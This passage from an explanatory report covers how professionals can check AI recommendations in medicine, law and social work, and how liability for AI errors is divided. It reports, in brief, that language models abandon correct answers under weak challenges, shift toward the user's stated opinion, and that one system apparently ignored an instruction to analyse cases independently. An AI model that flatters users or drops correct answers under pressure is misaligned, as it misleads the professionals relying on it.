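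Forcing methods can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The methods failed particularly among people who dislike mental effort. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and notes "alert fatigue" among physicians.

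An independent first judgement therefore makes most sense where the professional can judge the case competently alone and a missed error would do serious harm. It takes roughly as long as doing the case without AI, so a manager who bought the system to save time will save less of it. It also requires that the AI's answer can be hidden until the professional has recorded her own. A radiologist who finds a scan at the top of her queue already knows that the software flagged it, but she can still write down her reading before she opens the image slices that the software marked.

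### Showing how far to trust the recommendation

Another approach is to keep the recommendation visible and show how likely it is to be right. The best evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. Their earlier trial had shown that wrong recommendations lowered trained doctors' scores. In the new trial, they randomly assigned 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

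The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to give doctors realistic expectations. The second was a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

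The interval runs from a negligible benefit to a large one. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with errors, it was about 15 points in each of those. The doctors saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show whether the accuracy figure alone would have worked. That matters to employers because an accuracy figure is very easy to display, while the traffic light needs three more models to assess every recommendation.

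Errors may also have been easier for the traffic light to flag in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The registration lists the three rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models are more likely to share it, so the doctor may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

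A light that wrongly shows green can do more harm than no light. Suppose doctors catch half of all wrong recommendations without a light. With one, they catch 90% of those marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because green reassures them. If the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations, the doctors catch 76% of them. If it turns red for only 30%, they catch 41%, which is less than the 50% they catch without it. With these figures, the light must turn red for at least 43% of wrong recommendations to help. A hospital can measure this percentage on past cases before it shows the light to anyone.

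We cannot tell from the trial's overall result how the doctors behaved when the light was wrong. Some evidence about false reassurance comes from AI reviewers of computer code, which are in a similar position to a person using a tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. A false note that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. If people react the same way, a signal that only warns would be safer than one that also reassures, so an employer could keep the red light and drop the green one.

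Simple warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested this with an invented medical task in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. They adopted less of its bias when they were warned about its errors. "Wrong in one case in ten" may prompt more care than "90% accurate", though both give the same information.

### Explanations that make the answer easier to check

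In several experiments, people given explanations followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, even though many suppliers offer explanations as the remedy for over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues studied when people bother to use an explanation to verify an answer. Across five studies with 731 participants, according to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

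By this test, a paragraph number in a judgment helps a lawyer, but a list of the ten factors that most raised a family's risk score does not help a child-protection worker. She has to read the list and still assess the family, and the list may only make the score look well founded.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for AI advice with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one image. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, 9.7 points more often than those with the list, and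 7.2 points more often than those with the bare diagnosis.

When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. They followed wrong advice less often when they saw only a single diagnosis (25% to 31%) or a diagnosis with its reasoning (30%). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering anything else. The result counts against the view, favoured in the FDA's 2022 guidance, that a list protects doctors from automation bias better than a single recommendation does.

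The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. It did help compared with the list, but radiologists who saw only the diagnosis rejected wrong advice just as often. Part of the advantage may have come from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this, but another analysis, restricted to cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit. A hospital therefore has good reason to avoid the list, but weaker reason to adopt the step-by-step reasoning.

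### Questioning the output and tracing its sources

Professionals can also do some of this work themselves, without waiting for the supplier to explain the tool's results. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, where they used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists in all three departments less certain.

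All three departments formally had an expert checking an AI, but the check worked only in the department diagnosing lung cancer. Only its radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", in which they compared the tool's result with what they knew themselves and reconciled the two when they differed. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

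This was a field study of how people worked, so it does not prove that the lung cancer diagnoses became more accurate. The departments also had different tools and tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. The radiologists who questioned the tool's results spent a good deal of time doing so although they were already overstretched, which suggests that other departments won't adopt the habit just because a policy recommends it.

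To interrogate a flag on a head scan, a doctor might open the marked slice, ask what besides blood could look like that, and check an earlier scan for the same bright spot. If it was there two years ago, it is probably calcium.

A professional can check a language model's answer by questioning the model, but "Are you sure?" is a poor question to ask. Liu and Gao cite research in which models often abandoned a correct answer when challenged, even with a bad argument. A change of answer therefore gives a lawyer little evidence about whether the first answer was right. The user's own opinion also influences the model's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a model should not include her own diagnosis in the question.

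Asking what a recommendation assumes may work better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the accompanying draft. Before seeing the draft, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so staff opinion is an unreliable guide to which prompts to keep. Answering both questions may have been no better than answering one, or even worse.

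A professional can often look up whether an assumption is true. For example, a contract summary depends on the file containing the latest amendment, and a risk score depends on the people listed at an address still living there.

It helps to check longer outputs one claim at a time. Liu and Gao found that telling a model to treat the tool's notes with suspicion did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing the model which notes had failed, raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. A lawyer can do the same by listing every factual claim in a draft and finding a source for each. If she instead reads the draft through and stops only where something looks odd, she may miss errors, because little looks odd in fluent writing.

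### A second person

Like the grant officer's colleague, a second reader has to judge the case without knowing what anyone else concluded. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual arrangement in breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read the images independently and arbitration settles disagreements. Programmes differ in how much the readers learn about each other's findings. A second reader who sees both the AI's mark and a colleague's agreement with it has two reasons to look no further.

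*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that arbitration corrects the AI's mistakes only where the human readers do not share them. A department should therefore choose a second reader whose strengths differ from the AI's, such as a specialist in the kind of case the AI often gets wrong, even if another colleague is more accurate on average.

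Second opinions also make people more cautious about the AI, even when it is right. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), opinions from other people reduced over-reliance on an AI but increased under-reliance. That trade-off is worthwhile where wrong recommendations are common or dangerous, but not where the system is more accurate than the staff. Because a full second reading doubles the work, most employers will reserve it for cases where the first reader and the system disagree, as Kempt and Nagel's rule does. They should add a random sample of the cases where the two agree, since nobody would otherwise recheck the errors they share.

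### A second AI

A second AI is much cheaper than a second person, and many products now have one model check another. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both models accept as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from having similar weaknesses.

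If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found in one analysis for models from the same family, they would both accept 9.8%. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 10% of false claims would reduce it to 4.2%. In this example, a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different company, which buyers often look for.

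In the researchers' own tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families made little difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones would have. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly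 correlated.

People nevertheless find agreement among AIs persuasive. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked online participants to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Each participant made a prediction, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs that were each 70% accurate, and then decided. In two of the three tasks, participants made better decisions with three AIs than with one. Five AIs brought no further gain. When all three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When the AIs split two to one, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 60% to 75% of the time.

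The safest use of a second AI is therefore to look for disagreement. In the example with a correlation of 0.26, the second model would reject about 59% of the false claims that the first had accepted, and a person could examine those. The other 41% would look like confirmed facts, so the screen should not mark a claim as verified just because both models accepted it.

A single model can also contradict itself, which is easy to test. A lawyer could ask whether a clause is enforceable and then, in a new conversation, whether it is unenforceable. If the model says yes both times, one of the answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that asking about opposite claims exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' answers shared. In the rest, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so passing this test is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

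### When the answer can be looked up

For the draft brief with 25 citations, a lawyer or an assistant could work as follows:

1. Copy every citation and quotation into a separate list, along with the proposition that each is meant to support.
2. Open each case in a legal database, not in the tool that wrote the draft, and compare the name, reference, court and date.
3. Search the judgment for the quoted words.
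4. Read the cited passage and write one line on what it decides before looking again at the proposition. This is a small forcing step, because someone who has just read the draft's version tends to find it in the judgment.
5. Check whether a later decision has overruled the case.
6. Remove anything that fails. If the tool suggests a replacement, start again at step 2.

A second AI may help with the first step and could suggest which cases to read first, but it should not decide which ones to skip.

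### When it cannot

The child-protection worker can't look up whether a child will enter foster care within two years, so she has to protect her own judgement and test whatever she can:

1. Read the referral with the score hidden. Write down a provisional decision, the two or three facts that matter most, and what would change her mind.
2. Check the facts that the score depends on, such as who lives in the home and whether earlier referrals concerned the same child.
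3. Open the score together with its local record, meaning how often children with similar scores did enter care.
4. If the score and her decision point in different directions, look for a fact that one of them missed. A phone call or a visit may supply it.
5. If the difference remains and the possible harm is serious, give the referral to a colleague without either answer.

The first step adds little time, because she has to read the referral anyway. It fails if staff learn to write "no concerns" in the box to make the score appear. A supervisor can spot this by reading some entries.

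### Signs that checking has become a formality

People can end up clicking through any of these procedures without checking anything. Lebovitz and colleagues saw people accept AI recommendations without much reflection, which would have looked like review in a hospital's records. Managers therefore need measurements that distinguish this kind of acceptance from actual review.

An override rate close to zero can mean that staff are missing errors. If a random sample shows that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and staff override only 0.2% of all recommendations, they are catching at most one error in 25. Without the sample, the low rate could also come from an accurate system, which produces few overrides.

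A short review time is harder to excuse. A fast reader needs about 20 minutes for a 6,000-word file, so an official who approves it in 90 seconds has not read it. For comparison, the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent between ten and twelve minutes on a written case. Managers should look at the shortest reviews rather than the average, which a few long ones can raise. They should also look for runs of approvals seconds apart at the end of a shift. A long review time is weaker evidence of whether the official read the file, since it can stay open while the official is away.

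The most direct test is to plant errors. The employer slips a few recommendations it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue, counts how many of them staff catch, and stops the rest before anyone acts on them. If staff miss all of 30 planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident that they catch fewer than one in ten of that kind. The errors should resemble those the system actually makes, not just mistyped figures, which are easy to catch. Staff should know that the employer plants errors, but not when. If staff miss them, the employer should look at workload and screen design before blaming the reviewers, since a reviewer with five minutes for each file would miss them however the check was arranged.

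## Disagreeing with the system, and who is blamed when the decision is wrong

The professional and the system will sometimes disagree, even when the check is well arranged. Suppose a man arrives at the example hospital with sudden weakness down one side. If a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, a clot-dissolving drug may spare him a lasting disability, and it works better the sooner he gets it. If he has a bleed, the drug could kill him. The detector flags a bleed on his scan. The radiologist, reading the scan before she sees the flag, finds no bleed.

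### What the two opinions add up to

The detector's and the radiologist's opinions are both evidence about whether the man is bleeding. The hospital would waste some of that evidence if it always followed the detector because it is slightly more accurate, or always followed the radiologist because she is responsible for the reading.

Suppose the radiologist finds 85% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of the scans without one. In this hospital the odds of a bleed start at 2 to 98, and a flag multiplies them by 18. The radiologist sees nothing in 15% of bleeds and 90% of other scans, so her reading divides them by 6:

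odds of a bleed = 2/98 × 0.90/0.05 × 0.15/0.90 = 3/49

Odds of 3 to 49 are a probability of 5.8%, and counting scans gives the same answer. In a batch of 10,000 scans, the detector flags 180 bleeds, and she would miss 27 of them. It also raises 490 false flags, and she would clear 441 of those. She would therefore see no bleed on 468 flagged scans, and 27 of those scans, or 5.8%, would have one.

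She is therefore probably right, but giving the drug straight away would still be a mistake, because about one in 17 patients in this position is bleeding. Assuming a second look would catch the bleed, it is worth the delay if giving the drug to a patient who is bleeding does more than about 16 times as much harm as delaying it for one who isn't. That is very likely true when the drug can kill and a colleague can read the scan in ten minutes. If the detector had cleared the scan, the chance of a bleed after her reading would have been about 0.04%, and the doctors could have given the drug without a second look.

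A second radiologist could settle the matter only if he also saw no bleed. Assuming he is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a bleed would then fall to 1%. If he did see one, it would rise to 34%, and the doctors should hold back the drug until they have the result of a better test, such as an MRI scan.

The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. The 2% figure is an average for everyone who has a head scan at this hospital. If one in ten patients with this man's symptoms has a bleed, the same two opinions leave a 25% chance. The calculation also gives every "no bleed" reading the same weight. A radiologist who says that the bright spot is calcium and was there on a scan two years ago gives much stronger evidence than one who says only that she can't see anything.

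### When the radiologist has already seen the flag

The calculation multiplies the two figures, which is valid only if the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the detector's. If she saw the flag first, her 85% and 90% no longer apply, because they describe how she reads scans without it. The calculation would then need her accuracy on flagged scans when she knows about the flag, which could make her "no" stronger or weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

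| How she reads the 670 flagged scans | Real bleeds she dismisses (of 180) | False flags she dismisses (of 490) | Chance of a bleed when she sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the flag, with unrelated errors | 27 | 441 | 5.8% |
| After the flag, leaning towards it | 9 | 343 | 2.6% |
| After the flag, and used to ignoring it | 90 | 466 | 16% |

The second and third rows are invented, but both kinds of radiologist are plausible. One who tends to defer to the software dismisses a flag only when she feels sure, so her disagreement is good evidence that there is no bleed. Another, who has seen hundreds of false flags, dismisses nearly all false flags but also half of the real bleeds, so her disagreement lowers the chance of a bleed only from 27% to 16%. A doctor who reads "no bleed" from the radiology department can't tell which kind of radiologist wrote it.

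Reading the scan before seeing the detector's result removes this problem, but the radiologist's errors and the detector's can still be related in other ways. The bleeds that the detector finds are probably easier to see than average, so she would miss fewer of them than her usual 15%. Things that fool the detector, such as calcium, may also fool her. Instead of guessing, a hospital can count how many of the flagged scans that its radiologists dismissed over the past year turned out to show bleeds. That count already reflects any influence or similarity between the radiologists and the software.

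### When the system is better than the doctor

The radiologist and the detector are about equally good, but on some tasks the system is now much better than the professional. MAI-DxO, described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in a paper in *Science*, asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis step by step. Park (2026) explains in the Korean article *Better than a Doctor* that the system uses several simulated doctors to propose, debate and check diagnoses.

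EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

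If a doctor's errors are unrelated to the system's, and the two never make the same wrong diagnosis, these scores imply that when they disagree on a difficult case, the system is right about 76% of the time, the doctor 9% and neither 15%. The result does not depend much on their errors being unrelated. Even if the doctor were right in every case that the system got wrong, she would be right in only 21% of their disagreements. A doctor who overrode the system whenever she preferred her own diagnosis would do her patients a good deal of harm. She would do better on the emergency cases, but with unrelated errors the system would still be right in 68% of disagreements and the doctor in 15%.

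She can still have good grounds to override the system. With odds of about 76 to 9 against her, she needs a reason that is roughly nine times as likely to come up when she is right as when the system is. Knowing that the blood result behind the diagnosis came from another patient might be enough, and so might a physical sign that nobody entered in the record. In both examples she has information that the system lacked, so its 83% does not apply to her patient. A feeling that the diagnosis is odd is not enough, because these cases all involve unusual diagnoses.

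The comparison has other limits. The physicians were generalists, and Park relays an objection from TechCrunch, a technology news site, that hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A generalist who disagrees with the system should therefore consider a referral before an override. The cases were also simulations with known answers, and the journal publishes cases because they are puzzling. Most headaches have ordinary causes, so a system that is excellent at diagnosing rare diseases could still send too many people with headaches for tests. EconoTimes also points out that the scores don't measure the quality of treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

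The doctor can often order a test to distinguish between the two diagnoses instead of choosing one immediately. The test also helps in the 15 cases where neither is right.

Better AI systems may also change what the law requires of doctors. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care, which defines reasonable practice, may evolve to include AI. A patient might then sue a doctor for not consulting an AI system. Simulated cases would be weak evidence for such a claim, but a successful hospital trial would make it much stronger.

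### What mock jurors make of a missed bleed

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States must generally prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. A licensing board applies its own conduct rules and may act even if nobody sues. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to decide hypothetical ones.

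Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University published the first of two such experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. In each case the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some versions gave the AI's error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* sets out the results for the bleed:

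- When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the story did not mention AI, 56% did.
- When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50.0% did.
- When the AI had missed it too and participants learned its false omission rate, about a third did.

If the five groups were about the same size, each had around 130 people, so the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The gap between 72.9% and either figure is unlikely to be. Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing a bleed that the software had caught than for missing one when no software was used. The researchers call this an "AI penalty".

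Bernstein suspects that people think AI is "magic" and always right, and that learning its error rates corrects this belief. That makes sense when the AI found the bleed, because jurors who know that many flags are false can see why a radiologist might dismiss one. The explanation fits less well when the AI missed the bleed, since those jurors already knew it had made a mistake. A false omission rate is usually low, so the figure may instead have persuaded them that the radiologist had good reason to be reassured by the AI's all-clear.

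Error rates could also hurt a defendant, though they help if she acted sensibly on them. A radiologist in the illustrative hospital could tell a jury that 73% of flags are false. The patient's lawyer could reply that one in 17 flagged patients was bleeding even when she had looked and seen nothing, and ask why nobody took a second look before giving the drug.

### Reading the scan twice

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the story that 282 participants read. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and had a brain CT scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving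 drug, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

In the version given to 142 participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the version given to the other 140, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, with the same consequences, but 74.7% of the first group sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of the second. If the number of readings made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about 2 of 10,000 such experiments.

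Unlike the radiologist who read the scan once, the one who read it twice took a second look and formed a first opinion without the AI. Participants may have rewarded the extra effort, the independence or both. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag, would have separated the two effects. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that the researchers did not study the reasons.

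A radiologist's opinion is easier to combine with the detector's result if she formed it alone, which is a better reason for the first reading than its effect on juries. A second reading of the scan by the same radiologist adds less, because she will probably repeat any mistake she made. If the hospital has time for one more reading, a colleague should do it. No one has tested what jurors would think of that, but they seem unlikely to hold it against her.

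Reading twice is also weak protection, since more than half of the participants still sided with the patient.

### The pull towards defensive medicine

A doctor practises defensive medicine when she orders a test or treatment mainly to protect herself from blame. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and health costs rise for everyone.

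The radiologist in the illustrative hospital has an incentive to accept the software's flags. When she dismisses one, she is right 441 times out of 468 but gets no credit. In the other 27 cases, she may face a lawsuit in which the software's correct answer is evidence against her. If she accepts every flag, she avoids those lawsuits, but 441 people who were not bleeding bear the consequences.

Whether that is bad medicine depends on what the doctor does in response to the flag. Getting a second reading for all 468 patients means about 16 unnecessary readings for every bleed in the group, which is reasonable before giving a clot-dissolving drug. Refusing the drug to all 468 would be far worse, because some of the 441 without a bleed have a blocked artery and need it. Fear of blame can lead to either response, and a hospital can steer doctors towards a second reading by making it quick to get.

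Bernstein's figures don't support the conclusion that radiologists would be safer without the software. Among the 200 bleeds in the illustrative batch, a radiologist working alone misses 30. If every missed bleed led to a trial, and juries decided as the participants did, she would lose about 17 cases. With the software, 27 of those 30 bleeds are flagged. If she ignored every flag, the AI penalty would raise her losses to about 21 cases. But she only has to change her mind about six of the 27 to lose no more cases than she would without the software, and each of those changes also spares a patient from harm.

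All of these figures come from vignettes, short written stories that leave out most of a trial. The participants knew that the patient had been bleeding and had suffered severe harm, but the radiologist had to decide without knowing this. Real jurors would hear experts for both sides explain how hard the bleed was to see, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. They would also have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury, whereas participants in the *Nature Health* study judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Both studies used the same bleed, so we know little about how people would judge a missed fracture or a wrong prescription.

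The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because all the groups read equally simplified stories. Even so, good expert witnesses might shrink the differences by telling every jury about error rates. The researchers used invented cases because most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and those that reach trial take years. Expectations about juries also affect settlements, since an insurer who expects three in four jurors to side with the patient will offer more money than one who expects an even split.

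### Who absorbs the blame

Some professionals, unlike a radiologist who can look at the scan, take the blame for systems they could hardly influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do it. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

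Elish's claim fits the benefits caseworker with five minutes for each file better than the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag, because the radiologist had the scan in front of her and made the decision herself. To test it on radiologists, we should look at cases where the software was wrong and the radiologist followed it. Bernstein's participants were, if anything, slightly more lenient in that situation than when there was no AI. But they were asked only about the radiologist, so the experiment can't show how people would divide the blame if they could also hold the manufacturer or the hospital responsible, or how often patients would think of suing anyone else.

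Contracts can assign blame to the professional in advance. *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) was an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Nearly every supplier of medical software could write such a clause. It is fair if the doctor had the information and time to make a real decision, but if she had neither, it makes her responsible for a decision she had no means to make properly.

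One state's decision about one contract does not settle the law elsewhere. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are coming to hold the companies behind an AI system, from its developers to those that put it into use, responsible for its actions. But Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) that, for now, health care providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

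### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has campaigned on this question for some time. In an earlier policy, reproduced by Nashville Medical News, it argued that anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system should accept "all applicable liability" for it, and that developers of autonomous diagnostic and treatment systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The AMA has told the federal government that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to adopt AI.

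In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organisations. It argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the system's development and use is outside their control, as summarised in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). A hospital that signs a contract promising to cover a vendor's losses could have to pay for the vendor's mistake.

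In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible for harm caused by errors in an AI product that it requires doctors to use.

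These proposals rest on the principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. It is a good principle, and it does not always favour doctors. If a detector misses a bleed because an untested update made it worse, the manufacturer could have prevented the error. If a radiologist misses one because her hospital gave her two minutes per scan, the hospital could have prevented it. If she had plenty of time and dismissed a correct flag without opening the marked slice, she could have prevented the error, even if the hospital required her to use the software.

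The AMA's best example is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor can't verify the inputs. She can't correct an error she can't see, and blaming her for it would not make the next patient safer. The developer could make the software show which results are missing, and the hospital could keep the records up to date.

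The shield would do less for the radiologist, because it covers only software used "as intended". Triage software is meant to reorder the queue while a radiologist still reads every scan. If she skimmed a cleared scan and missed a bleed, she wasn't using the software as intended, so the shield would not protect her. If she read it carefully and missed a very faint bleed, she probably met the standard of care and didn't need the shield. The shield would matter most for systems meant to replace part of the doctor's judgement.

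Shielding doctors from liability also has drawbacks for patients. A doctor who can't lose a lawsuit has one less reason to question a recommendation, though her conscience and her licensing board would still give her others. An injured patient who can't sue the doctor needs to be able to sue a company that can pay, which is why the AMA's demand for compulsory insurance is essential to the plan. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from the shield, so legislators should also consult patients' groups.

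Moving all liability to developers could lead them to make overcautious software. A manufacturer that paid for every missed bleed, but for no other error, could protect itself by flagging many more scans. Suppose it raised the illustrative detector's sensitivity from 90% to 98% and let its specificity fall from 95% to 80%. In 10,000 scans, the detector would miss 4 bleeds instead of 20 but raise 1,960 false alarms instead of 490. Only 9% of its flags would be right, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore them.

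Hospitals and device makers have mostly argued about who should monitor AI and how strictly, which overlaps with liability but doesn't directly answer the AMA. Bettelheim writes that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring their systems' performance, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Each group would leave much of the monitoring to others. Hospitals are right that they can't inspect a model, but they can count false flags and missed bleeds among their own patients, which manufacturers can't do without hospital records.

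The argument is becoming more urgent as systems begin to act with less supervision. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He sees a sign of change in the fact that Doctronic, the company testing AI prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and he says that Utah is considering shared liability. Insurance could also give companies a reason to measure how often their systems make mistakes, because an insurer that has to pay for those mistakes can charge more if a company can't provide the error rate.

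### The European rules on defective products

The European Union has moved some of the risk to manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who sues under it must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

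The directive helps patients prove a defect in an opaque system, which would otherwise be very hard. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has a plausible claim. If technical or scientific complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

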